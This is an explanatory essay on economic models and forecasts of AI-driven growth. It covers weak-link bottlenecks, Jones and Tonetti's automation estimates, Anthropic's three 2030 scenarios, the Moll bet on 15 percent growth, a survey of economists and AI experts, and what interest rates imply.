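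Even the smaller gains would be large by the standards of rich countries. Jones and Tonetti calculate that a 50 percent gain spread over a decade would add about five percentage points to annual growth, or slightly over four with compounding. Growth would fall back after that decade because the gain happens only once.

The calculation also leaves out that cheap software could help people invent better technology, and could increase s by running machines that take over further tasks. The 2 percent gain is therefore the value of perfecting what software does now, which is much less than the value of everything perfect software would make possible.

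### When growth runs away despite weak links

Aghion and colleagues also work out when automation would make growth accelerate without limit. If σ is below 1, this requires machines to take over every essential task in either production or research, and the result then depends on which.

In an AK economy, where machines do all the work of producing goods, the growth rate keeps rising if technology improves steadily, but output stays finite at any given date.

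If machines do all the research while people still produce the goods, output can become infinite at a finite date, because higher output pays for more machine researchers. This happens only if β, which measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find as technology advances, is below 1. The estimate for the United States is 3.1.

With σ at exactly 1, partial automation can be enough. If f_Y is the share of production that machines do and f_R is their share of research, growth diverges when

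f_Y + f_R/β > 1

This condition is similar to, but simpler than, the one Davidson and colleagues derived for an economy with separate software and chip research. f_Y includes the work that ordinary machines already do. With β at 3.1 and half of research automated, machines would have to do 84 percent of production to meet the condition.

An intelligence explosion might not make output explode. Aghion and colleagues consider an AI that improves itself until its productivity at mental work is infinite. Physical work would then limit output, unless the AI could also keep inventing ways to make physical work more productive.

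Some limits would remain even if machines did everything. Better researchers cannot find ideas that don't exist, and natural laws restrict some essential processes. Computers have become about 100 billion times faster since the Second World War, but thermodynamics sets a maximum efficiency for power plants that run on heat. If each new product made the previous one obsolete almost at once, firms would also have little reason to pay people for any part of research that still needed them.

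Steady automation of research makes technology improve faster, but the rate of improvement does not keep rising. Suppose machines take over 2 percent of the remaining research tasks each year and σ is 0.5. Researchers then concentrate on a shrinking set of tasks, which raises effective research effort by about 4 percent a year. If β is 3.1 and the number of researchers grows by 1 percent a year, technology improves by 1.6 percent a year, compared with 0.3 percent without automation.

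### How much past growth came from automation

Jones and Tonetti try to find out how fast this process has been. They begin with an observation about firms. A firm hands a task to a machine at the point where the machine becomes as cheap as a worker, so the switch itself saves almost nothing. The benefit comes afterwards, because machines keep improving faster than people do. In their accounting,

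TFP growth = baseline + capital's share of income × (improvement of machines − improvement of people)

The baseline combines gains from people getting better at their tasks with gains unrelated to automation. Official statistics include TFP growth and capital's share, but nobody publishes the share of tasks that machines do.

Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to estimate the share of tasks that machines do. For each industry, the tool listed 100 to 150 essential tasks that people could in principle perform, such as attaching tires in a car factory, and estimated what fraction of each task was automated at ten-year intervals. By these estimates, machines did 33 percent of the tasks in American private business in 1950, 55 percent in 1975, 72 percent in 2000 and 81 percent in 2023. That means they took over about 1.7 percent of the remaining human tasks each year.

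The next table shows the results with σ at 0.3. The last column gives the estimated share of actual TFP growth that would have been lost if machines had kept improving but had taken over no new tasks after the starting year.

| Sector and starting year | Remaining tasks automated per year | How much faster machines improved than people, per year | TFP growth lost without new automation |
|---|---|---|---|
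| Private business, 1950 | 1.7% | 3.6 points | 87% |
| Agriculture, 1950 | 2.0% | 3.2 points | 28% |
| Computers, 1987 | 4.2% | 9.5 points | 20% |
| Motor vehicles, 1987 | 2.4% | 5.5 points | 57% |
| Retail trade, 1987 | 1.6% | 8.5 points | 50% |
| Software, 1987 | 3.2% | 3.8 points | 50% |

The figures in the last two columns are lower bounds if machines tend to take over the tasks with the highest labour costs. The loss for private business is so large because of the cost disease. If machines had still done only their 1950 tasks, they would have become so cheap that capital's share of income would have fallen almost to zero instead of reaching 42 percent, and further improvements to them would hardly have mattered.

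These results depend heavily on the chatbot's estimates. If the true rate of automation were half as high, machines in private business might have improved only 0.1 points a year faster than people. In a January 2026 draft, Jones and Tonetti described the ChatGPT measure as the "weak link" of their results, and they plan to repeat the exercise many times. The results also depend on σ. The loss for private business is 57 percent when σ is 0.1 and 134 percent when it is 0.5, which would mean productivity fell.

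### Two simulations of the future

Jones and Tonetti add research to the model for their simulations. People spend part of output on research, and the new ideas improve machines much more than they improve workers. Better machines then take over more tasks in production and research, which raises output and funds more research. They set β at 3, close to the estimate for the American economy.

The model is run with two rates of machine improvement. One is the rate for private business, and the other is the computer industry's rate, applied to every machine in the economy.

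| | AI continues past patterns | All machines improve as in the computer industry |
|---|---|---|
| How much faster machines improve than people | 3.6 points a year | 9.5 points a year |
| Growth at the start | 2.0% | 4.2% |
| Later growth | 2.5% by 2075 | nearly 10% by 2040 |
| Income per person | 13% above the old trend in 2060 | infinite before 2060, unless some tasks always need people |

The economy in the faster simulation starts out growing about twice as fast as the real one, so its dates are not forecasts. The simulation does show that weak links can delay an explosion for decades even when the feedback is strong. In the slower simulation, output looks the same for 75 years whether machines eventually do every task or people keep 3 percent of them forever.

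The strength of the feedback is approximately

Φ = (people's improvement + x/(1−σ)) / output growth

where x is the share of remaining human tasks that machines take over each year. Growth diverges if Φ is above 1. It is about 0.95 in the slower simulation, which puts the economy on a very gradual path towards growth of 19 percent a year, and about 2.06 in the faster one. In the January draft, which set σ at 0.5, Φ was 1.40 even with AI continuing past patterns. Jones and Tonetti calculated that output would then become infinite in about 178 years.

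That change in σ had little effect on the forecast for the coming decades. Projected income in 2060 was 19 percent above trend in the January draft and 13 percent above it in the March version. Replacing the private business rate of machine improvement with the computer industry's rate had a much larger effect. The versions differ in other ways, but the comparison suggests that the forecast of slow growth depends at least as much on the assumption that automation keeps its historical pace as on the strength of the weak links.

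Newer simulations give similar results. In the May 2026 slides for *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, growth rises gradually to about 3 percent if AI continues past patterns. If machines improve as fast as computers, growth reaches 13 percent by 2040, faster than in the March version. According to Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blog post responding to Jones, the newer paper sets σ at only 0.2.

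Jones warns in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that AI's harms may arrive sooner than its benefits. Output rises only after nearly all the weak links have improved, but someone could do great damage by using AI to break a single link, for instance by hacking the financial system.

### Evidence on how easily tasks replace one another

Most of the statistical evidence on σ concerns substitution between capital and labour, rather than between tasks. Jones and Tonetti cite a review of many studies in which the average elasticity is 0.3, and newer estimates between 0.4 and 0.7. These estimates include the effect of firms giving machines new tasks, which they can do when machines become cheaper, so σ between tasks should be lower. Both 0.3 and 0.5 are reasonable values on this evidence, but the gain from infinitely good cognitive work would be more than twice as large at 0.5.

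The computer industry provides a more direct test. If computing could easily replace other inputs, its share of income should have risen as it got cheaper. Instead, the share of American business income that went to computers and related equipment rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 percent during the late 1990s, then fell to 3.0 percent, which is what weak links would produce. But the data mostly describe computers that helped people with their work, and largely predate the boom in AI data centres. If AI takes over many more tasks, computing's share could start to rise even with σ below 1.

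The falling productivity of American capital also suggests that tasks are complements. By the usual measure, it fell by 1 percent a year between 1950 and 2023, although machines clearly improved. Jones and Tonetti explain that automation spreads machines over more tasks, so each task gets fewer of them. That would lower the measured productivity of capital only if tasks are complements. If they were substitutes, automation would raise it.

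In work from 2015 that Aghion and colleagues cite, the economist William Nordhaus used reasoning like this to devise tests for an approaching singularity. If computing were about to replace other inputs, its share of spending should rise, capital's share of income should rise, and productivity growth should speed up. Nordhaus concluded that a singularity was not near. Jones and Tonetti's more recent data are mixed. Capital's share rose from 33 percent in 2000 to 42 percent in 2023, as expected if a singularity were approaching, but computing's share fell. Capital's share can also rise for unrelated reasons, such as higher profits, so a rise is weak evidence without the other signs.

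Programmers' experience with AI also fits the idea of weak links. At Anthropic, code per engineer has risen about twice as much as the productivity gain engineers report. One possible reason is that AI writes longer programs. Another is that people still have to decide what to build and check the results, which would limit how much more work they finish. If writing code took half of a programmer's time and nothing else changed, even instant coding would only double the programmer's finished work.

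Slightly better AI could bring much larger gains, even if today's are small. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models production as a series of steps, in which AI can carry out several neighbouring steps without human involvement. Suppose a job has ten steps that each take a person an hour, and checking an unbroken run of AI steps, of any length, also takes an hour. If AI can do only every other step, the person spends five hours working and five hours checking, so AI saves no time. If AI can do every step except the fifth, the person works for one hour and checks for two. If it can do all ten steps, the person spends only one hour checking.

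### Whether automation can outrun the bottlenecks

Weak links hold output back only while people still do them, so fast automation can overcome even a low σ, as Davidson and colleagues concluded. If machines were so abundant that only human tasks limited output, that limit would rise each time automation let people concentrate on fewer tasks.

| Remaining human tasks that machines take over each year | Growth of the limit if σ = 0.3 | Growth of the limit if σ = 0.5 |
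|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2.9% | 4.1% |
| 10% | 16% | 23% |
| 20% | 38% | 56% |
| 50% | 169% | 300% |

If σ is 0.3, growth of 30 percent a year would require machines to take over about 17 percent of the remaining human tasks every year, roughly ten times the historical rate. It would also require enough chips, robots and energy to do those tasks. For growth to keep accelerating, the rate of automation would have to keep rising.

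A few tasks that always needed people would eventually stop this, but perhaps not for a long time. In Jones and Tonetti's figures, people still do 19 percent of tasks. If that share fell to 5 percent and stayed there, output could rise about eightfold with σ at 0.3, provided that people moved freely to the remaining tasks. Over 20 years, that would be about 11 percent growth a year.

Bayesian Investor expects automation to be much faster than that, predicting that robots will match ordinary workers at general physical labour by around 2030 and that growth will reach at least 30 percent a year by 2040. In the models, once robots can do every task that growth requires, σ between human and machine tasks no longer matters, and energy or materials become the bottleneck. The prediction about robots has much less support, because it assumes that the trend in METR's time horizons, which come mostly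 from software tasks, extends to physical work. Self-driving cars are a reason for caution because, as Jones points out, they have taken more than 20 years to develop since the American defence research agency DARPA held a robot car race in 2005.

Bayesian Investor's stronger point is that the historical data end between 2017 and 2023, before AI could do much of the work it does now. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, similarly doubts that numbers estimated from the past will still apply. For instance, AI might help scientists combine earlier discoveries, which would lower β. Jones and Tonetti's model also has a single stock of ideas that improves machines at every task, so it cannot represent AI that speeds up its own development before the rest of the economy changes. Coey acknowledges that suggesting such additions is much easier than building a model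 with them.

Coey also argues that inventors will work on the bottlenecks because the rewards are greatest there. History gives only limited support for this. Care and teaching have been expensive for decades, so the rewards for automating them were already large, yet productivity in both grew slowly. General-purpose AI might succeed where more specialised machines failed, but data from before it existed cannot show whether it will.

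The elasticity of substitution may also be higher over long periods than most estimates suggest, because people have time to redesign products to avoid a scarce task instead of finding a machine to do it. Households, for example, replaced servants with washing machines and ready meals rather than with machines that worked the way servants did. Longer records could show whether σ rises over several decades, but not how easily people would replace the last few human tasks in an economy where machines did all the others.

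We can more easily check whether automation has already sped up. In *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* (March 2026), Imas concluded that revised American data were beginning to show gains from AI, but Carollo and colleagues attribute the recent improvement mostly to older causes. If machines had taken over 17 percent of the remaining human tasks each year since 2023, people would have lost more than 40 percent of those tasks by 2026, compared with about 5 percent at the historical rate. Most firms still used AI lightly or not at all, so automation across the whole economy was almost certainly much slower than 17 percent a year up to mid-2026. This does not test predictions about robots that can do general physical work, because companies have yet to build them.

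## How much growth do economists and AI developers expect by the mid-2030s?

Most published forecasts fall between almost no change and a doubling of the economy every year. Near the low end, the economist Daron Acemoglu expects AI to add about 0.1 percentage points to annual growth (cited in Harford, 2025, *If AI lifts off, will living standards follow?*). The investment firm ARK Invest considers total growth of 7 percent plausible, and some AI developers expect far more. Much of the gap comes from the numbers forecasters put into their models, because almost the same formula can produce a very low or a very high forecast.

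### One formula with different numbers

Acemoglu's 2024 estimate and a higher one that Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel published the same year both use the rule

productivity gain = share of work that AI affects × cost saving on that work

If AI affects 10 percent of all work and makes that work 20 percent cheaper, the economy can produce the same output for 2 percent less, so total factor productivity (TFP) rises by about 2 percent. This calculation is accurate only for fairly small changes and leaves out new products and faster research.

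Acemoglu estimated that AI could affect about 20 percent of work, and that employers would find AI worth using for 23 percent of that within ten years. Early trials suggested that AI would cut labour costs by about 27 percent, and labour made up a little over half the cost of the work. The table lists his numbers beside Aghion and Bunel's. They considered a range of values for each input, so the second column shows one combination that produces their middle estimate.

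| Input | Acemoglu | Inputs that give Aghion and Bunel's middle estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Work that AI could affect | 20% | 60% |
| Share of it worth doing with AI within ten years | 23% | 50% |
| Saving in labour costs | 27% | 40% |
| Labour's share of the cost | 57% | 57% |
| TFP gain over ten years | 0.7% | 6.8% |
| TFP gain per year | 0.07 points | 0.68 points |

No single input differs by more than a factor of three between the two estimates, but together the differences make the higher estimate almost ten times the lower one. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) trace the higher estimate to ratings of what GPT-4, a language model from 2023, could do with extra software built around it. They report that Aghion and Bunel's estimates range from 0.5 to 1.3 percentage points a year. Aghion and Bunel expect the gains to be temporary unless AI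 also automates research.

AI progress has made two of Acemoglu's inputs outdated. His 20 percent figure reflects what language models could do in 2023, and today's models can complete far longer tasks. His 23 percent figure comes from a study of the cost of building and running computer vision systems, but the price of using AI at a fixed level of performance has since fallen at least ninefold a year.

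Acemoglu's estimate of the cost saving from AI has held up better. Recent trials still support a figure close to it, though some estimates are much higher. Adoption has also been slow. He told the Kent Clark Center, which polls leading economists, that people need time to perfect AI applications and complex organisations need time to adopt them.

### Anthropic's three scenarios

In September 2026 the Anthropic Institute, part of the AI developer Anthropic, published a model of the American economy up to 2030. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, start from nearly the same rule:

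TFP gain ≈ 0.6 × m × d × a

Here 0.6 is labour's share of income, m is the share of people's work that AI can affect, and d is the share of that work done with AI. The saving, a, is in logarithms, so 0.45 means costs fall by 36 percent. AI can affect only cognitive work, which makes up 62 percent of employment. Tasks are complements, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5.

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
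|---|---|---|---|
| Work that AI can affect (m) | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of it done with AI (d) | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Fall in the cost of that work | 26% | 36% | 55% |
| Share of AI's work done without a person | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| TFP, compared with no AI | +0.7% | +3.1% | +13.4% |
| GDP, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth in the year to 2030 | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Unemployment | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

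Each of m, d and a is at most three times as large in the extreme scenario as in the modest one, but their product is 20 times as large. Even the modest scenario reaches, by 2030, the TFP gain that Acemoglu predicts over ten years.

All three scenarios start from the same estimates for mid-2026, when AI could affect 14 percent of work and people used it for a tenth of that, or about 1.4 percent of all work. To reach the extreme scenario's 30 percent by the start of 2030, that share would have to grow about 2.4-fold every year, compared with 1.35-fold in the modest scenario. The scenarios differ little before 2028, so growth figures for 2026 and 2027 won't help much in judging which is closest to what is happening.

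The growth rates are also a poor guide to the mid-2030s. In the extreme scenario, a burst of automation would end once AI did all the cognitive work it could, and about half of that work would still be left in 2030. Korinek and colleagues stop at 2030 mainly because their model leaves out robots, which could prolong the burst by taking over physical work.

Faster research adds very little. In the extreme scenario, the stock of ideas is only 0.6 percent larger in 2030 than it would be without AI. Research funding follows a fixed path as a share of GDP, so when output is about a third higher, research effort is too. At the returns that Bloom and colleagues measured, this extra effort would eventually raise the stock of ideas by about 10 percent, but most of the gain would take decades.

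This result follows largely from how the model treats research. In the model, new ideas make workers more productive but do not help AI take over more tasks, so it cannot produce the accelerating feedback loops that other economists study. Any speedup from AI improving its own development has to be built into the assumed inputs. Korinek and colleagues call their estimate of the research effect a likely lower bound, and some outside reviewers told Anthropic that the model might understate how much AI could speed up technological progress.

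### What scarce capital and slow adoption would change

Automation moves work from people to machines, so the economy needs more chips, data centres and other equipment. In the extreme scenario, the capital stock is 56 percent larger in 2030 than it would be without AI, and the extra capital adds more to GDP than the rise in total factor productivity does. If capital were harder to add, its owners could charge more for it, output would rise less, and wages might fall.

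The model represents this with an elasticity of capital supply, the percentage rise in the capital stock when the rental price of capital rises by 1 percent. Korinek and colleagues set it at 3. They acknowledge that five years of saving at past rates would imply a lower figure, but investors around the world can finance data centres, and builders can complete them in a year or two.

The next table shows solutions to the model's main equations for other values. The calculations assume that everyone who loses a job finds another, and they leave out the small effect of new ideas. The table's output gain for the extreme scenario is therefore larger than the published 32 percent, which allows for high unemployment.

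| Elasticity of capital supply | GDP, substantial | Average wage, substantial | GDP, extreme | Average wage, extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited | +11% | +5% | +58% | +29% |
| 3 | +9% | +2% | +43% | +7% |
| 1 | +7% | −2% | +29% | −14% |

With no extra capital, GDP in the substantial scenario would be only about 2 percent higher than without AI, and the average wage would be about 10 percent lower. Workers would lose tasks to machines without gaining the cheap and plentiful equipment that normally makes their remaining work more productive.

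Slow adoption would reduce growth even more. If AI were as capable as in the extreme scenario, but people used it for only 20 percent of the work it could affect instead of 60 percent, GDP would rise by about 12 percent instead of 43, by the same calculation. Adoption was still limited in late 2025, when 18 percent of American firms used AI, according to Census figures that Korinek and colleagues cite. These firms tended to be larger and employed 32 percent of workers, but most used AI for only a few tasks.

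Anthropic sells AI, so it has an interest in how people picture AI's economic effects, though this model doesn't consistently produce high numbers. Its authors include Charles Jones, whose own simulations with Christopher Tonetti found much slower growth, and they state that their views are not necessarily Anthropic's. In *What will our economic future look like?*, the public version of the model, Anthropic reports that some reviewers considered the extreme scenario only a thought experiment, while others thought the modest one understated effects already visible in the data.

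The scenarios also have no probabilities attached, which some accounts of the model have obscured. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told a meeting of the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank in October 2026 that American output could reach $44 trillion by 2030. The News International's *AI could boost US GDP to $44 trillion by 2030* (2026) presented this as the model's forecast and called it nearly a doubling. The figure comes from the extreme scenario, and a rise from $30 trillion to $44 trillion is 47 percent, including growth that would have happened without AI.

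### Five assumptions behind double-digit growth

Two economists who are very optimistic about AI's abilities still think growth above 10 percent is extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, consider 4 to 5 percent a more reasonable baseline, though they stress the uncertainty and do not call it a forecast. They accept that double-digit growth is possible in theory, and that a textbook Solow model can produce it once machines replace labour. In practice, they argue, it would require five assumptions to hold together:

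- Automation happens quickly and across the whole economy.
- People keep spending heavily on the things that machines produce.
- Someone buys the extra output, and firms invest to produce it.
- AI does not cause cyber incidents that destroy economic value.
- AI automates research and makes technology improve explosively.

Slow adoption would break the first assumption, and weak links would break the second if they took most of people's spending.

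The third concerns demand, which most growth models take for granted because they assume that people spend or invest all their income. *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, an essay on Imas's blog, discusses the common worry that workers who lose their jobs won't be able to buy what the machines make. According to the essay, the main growth forecasts were all positive, and the economic papers behind them did not discuss an AI-driven collapse in demand.

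In Anthropic's extreme scenario, workers as a group earn about $20 trillion a year, almost exactly what they would have earned without AI, so their total spending need not fall. All of the additional $11 trillion goes to the owners of capital. If they tried to hold it as cash or safe bonds instead of spending it or investing it in new equipment, firms would have unsold goods and would cut production. Governments and central banks could respond with transfers or lower interest rates. Korinek and colleagues leave such failures of demand out of their model, so its growth rates hold only if spending keeps up with production.

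Cyber incidents seem less likely to prevent fast growth. An attack that shut down a tenth of the economy for a month would reduce that year's output by less than 1 percent. To keep growth in single digits for a decade, attacks would have to be far more destructive, happen repeatedly, or make firms afraid to use AI at all.

The fifth assumption may not be necessary. In Anthropic's extreme scenario, output grows by 15 percent even though ideas improve at 2.0 percent a year, only slightly faster than the previous 1.7. But once AI had taken over most cognitive work, double-digit growth could continue only if robots also took over physical work or technology improved much faster.

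Moll and Imas recommend thinking about how rich a country will become before choosing a growth rate, and they expect most people to choose lower rates this way. Growth of 4.7 percent a year doubles output in 15 years, while 16.6 percent multiplies it by ten. After 30 years at 16.6 percent, people would be 100 times as rich. This exercise is a useful check on careless forecasts, but a very large increase is not impossible just because it sounds strange. China grew at 10 percent a year while it was catching up, a pace that multiplies output by 17 in 30 years.

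### What AI developers expect

Many people who build AI expect growth far above 5 percent. Moll and Imas cite Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who has said AI could push growth to about 10 to 15 percent a year. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote that the coming decade could bring growth of 30 percent or more. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, advised people to plan for "economic doublings" in the 2030s, which Moll and Imas interpret as growth of 100 percent a year.

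The table shows how much output would rise if each rate lasted ten years. Not all of these forecasters expect their rate to last that long.

| Forecaster | Growth per year | Output after ten years at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gad Levanon, economist | 3–4%, through 2031 | 1.3 to 1.5 times as high |
| Moll and Imas | 4–5% | 1.5 to 1.6 times |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | 10–15% | 2.6 to 4 times |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | 30% or more | at least 14 times |
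| Sholto Douglas, Anthropic | 100% | about 1,000 times |

In his forecast, reported in EconoTimes' *AI Economy Roundup Spotlights 15% GDP Per Capita Bet and Growth Outlook* (2026), Levanon assumes that the economy avoids a recession. He expects a second investment boom as companies build products that use AI, such as robots and driverless trucks.

Elon Musk, who runs the AI developer SpaceX, has made shorter-term forecasts. He had predicted double-digit growth within 12 to 18 months. In September 2026 he guessed that AI would roughly double American growth to about 4 percent in 2027, and "maybe even more", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Elon Musk predicts AI will push US GDP growth to 4%* (2026). Federal Reserve officials' median projection for 2027 was 2.4 percent that month, according to The News International's *Elon Musk's 2027 AI forecast* (2026). One year at 4 percent would not show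 that growth was about to reach 10 percent, since data centre construction alone could explain much of the rise.

Moll and Imas suspect that people in the industry extrapolate from their own surroundings, where AI has already transformed the work. They also mention wishful or self-interested reasoning and the appeal of elegant equations. Developers know things that outsiders don't, such as what unreleased models can do. This helps them forecast capabilities, but it is much less useful for predicting how quickly a hospital or a building firm will change.

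### The bet on 15 percent growth

In August 2026 Moll offered to bet against very fast growth, and several people accepted. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sets out the terms. The fast-growth side wins if, in any quarter up to the end of 2033, American output per person is at least 15 percent above the highest level it had reached a year or more earlier. Growth is measured from the previous peak so that a rebound from a deep recession doesn't count. AI systems never count as people, even if official statistics one day include them in the population.

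Tom Cohen, Google DeepMind researcher Samuel Albanie, and the philosopher William MacAskill first took the fast-growth side, staking $60,000 against $240,000. MacAskill, who co-wrote *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, will give any winnings to charity. Andrew Ho joined Moll on the other side. Imas, who also works at Google DeepMind, then joined Moll, and Albanie raised his stake, bringing the total to $425,000 by the start of September (Smith 2026, *Roundup #88*). Smith notes that the fast-growth side consists mostly of AI researchers and the other side mostly of economists.

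By November, the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel had joined the fast-growth side of the bet and Robin Hanson had joined the other side, according to EconoTimes. Hanson's model predicts explosive growth once machines can replace workers, so his bet against it by 2033 does not mean he rules it out later.

At odds of four to one, someone who cares only about the expected payout should bet on fast growth if they think its chance is above 20 percent, so they can accept the bet without thinking that 15 percent growth is likely. If five independent assumptions each have a 72 percent chance of holding, the chance that all five hold is about 20 percent. A person could therefore find each of Moll and Imas's assumptions plausible and still be close to indifferent about taking the bet.

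The odds are an imperfect measure of what the two sides believe. If output per person grew by 15 percent in a year, most of the bettors would probably be much richer, so winning $100,000 would matter less to the fast-growth side and losing it would hurt Moll's side less. This makes the bet less attractive to the fast-growth side and more attractive to Moll's side than the odds alone suggest.

Under Anthropic's extreme scenario, the fast-growth side would just win the bet. The scenario's 15.4 percent rate is continuously compounded, equivalent to a rise of 16.6 percent over the year, or about 16 percent per person.

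### What a broader survey found

Forecasters who publish essays or make public bets may hold unusual views. The Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago and the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a wider group between October 2025 and February 2026. The final sample included 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and policy organisations, 38 "superforecasters" with a record of accurate predictions, and 401 members of the public. Karger and colleagues paid them to spend about eight hours on the questions.

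Participants forecast average GDP growth for 2025–2029 and 2045–2049, then forecast it again assuming rapid AI progress. In that scenario, by 2030 AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, shortens years of research to months or days, and controls robots that can help in any home or factory. Its work is as cheap and reliable as people's is today.

| Group | 2025–2029 | 2045–2049 | 2025–2029, rapid AI progress | 2045–2049, rapid AI progress |
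|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.3% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.0% | 3.7% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.7% | 4.0% |
| General public | 2.4% | 2.8% | 3.5% | 4.5% |

The figures are medians, and the survey had no question about the mid-2030s. Even the lowest forecasts were above official growth projections, which are typically about 2.0 percent for the medium run and 1.7 percent for the long run.

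Economists in the survey gave rapid AI progress only a 14 percent chance. They might give it a higher chance now, because most of the evidence that progress has sped up appeared after the survey ended. But expecting faster progress would not raise their growth forecasts much, since they forecast growth of only 3.3 percent in the next few years even if progress was rapid. Moll and Imas have a higher baseline of 4 to 5 percent, although they are on the sceptical side of the bet.

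The economists' long-run forecast is harder to reconcile with the growth models. By the late 2040s, robots that could work in any factory would have existed for almost 20 years, yet the median economist expected growth of 3.5 percent. This may be partly because the scenario describes what AI can do, not how widely people use it. Employers also save nothing by replacing a worker with a machine that costs as much, until its price falls. Still, 20 years is a long time for prices to fall and firms to adapt. A forecast this low makes sense only if regulation, human preferences or weak links keep holding output back.

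Individual economists were much less certain than the medians suggest. Under rapid progress, their typical range for growth in the late 2040s was 1 to 7 percent, with a one in ten chance of higher growth. For AI experts, the range was 2.3 to 9.3 percent.

Karger and colleagues' survey also suggests that most of the variation in long-run growth forecasts comes from different views about what very capable AI would do to the economy. Tom Cunningham had argued instead that forecasters mostly disagree about how capable AI will become. Asterisk Magazine's *Why can’t technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) similarly suggests that the two sides have different starting beliefs, which would explain why discussing AI has changed so few minds.

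The organisers contacted 4,866 experts, but only 121 ended up in the final sample, including just two of the well-known economists they had invited. Adjusting the economists' results for experience and location made little difference, but the organisers could not adjust for the possibility that people interested in AI were more likely to take part.

### What interest rates imply about investors' expectations

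Investors have far more money at stake than the people in the bet, and the prices of bonds depend partly on how much growth they expect. People who expect to be much richer in ten years have less reason to save today, and more reason to borrow. Lenders then have to offer a higher real interest rate, which is the rate after inflation. In the standard theory,

real interest rate = impatience + θ × growth of consumption

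where impatience is how much people prefer to spend now instead of later, and θ measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value to people as they get richer. Fear of an AI catastrophe should also raise interest rates, because saving is pointless for someone who doesn't expect to live to spend the money. Low rates would therefore be evidence that investors expect neither outcome soon.

The table gives an example with impatience at 1 percent and θ at 1. Consumption normally grows by 2 percent a year. In the fast case, it grows by 2 percent a year for five years and then by 15 percent a year for five years.

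| Investors' probability of the fast case | Real interest rate on a ten-year bond |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0% |
| 20% | 4.0% |
| 50% | 5.7% |
| 100% | 9.5% |

In 2025 the real interest rate on ten-year American government bonds was around 2 percent, which would be hard to explain if investors were confident that explosive growth was coming within the decade. It is much weaker evidence against investors seeing a 20 percent chance of such growth, because that chance raises the rate in the example by only one percentage point. Inflation policy, government borrowing and demand for safe assets can all move rates by that much.

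Interest rates tended to be higher before periods of faster growth in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia over the past few decades. But growth in those countries stayed within a narrow range, so the record cannot show how well investors would foresee unprecedented growth. Bond prices might also fail to reflect an AI boom if the gains went to a small number of people. The savers who buy most bonds would then not expect to become much richer, so they would have little reason to save less.
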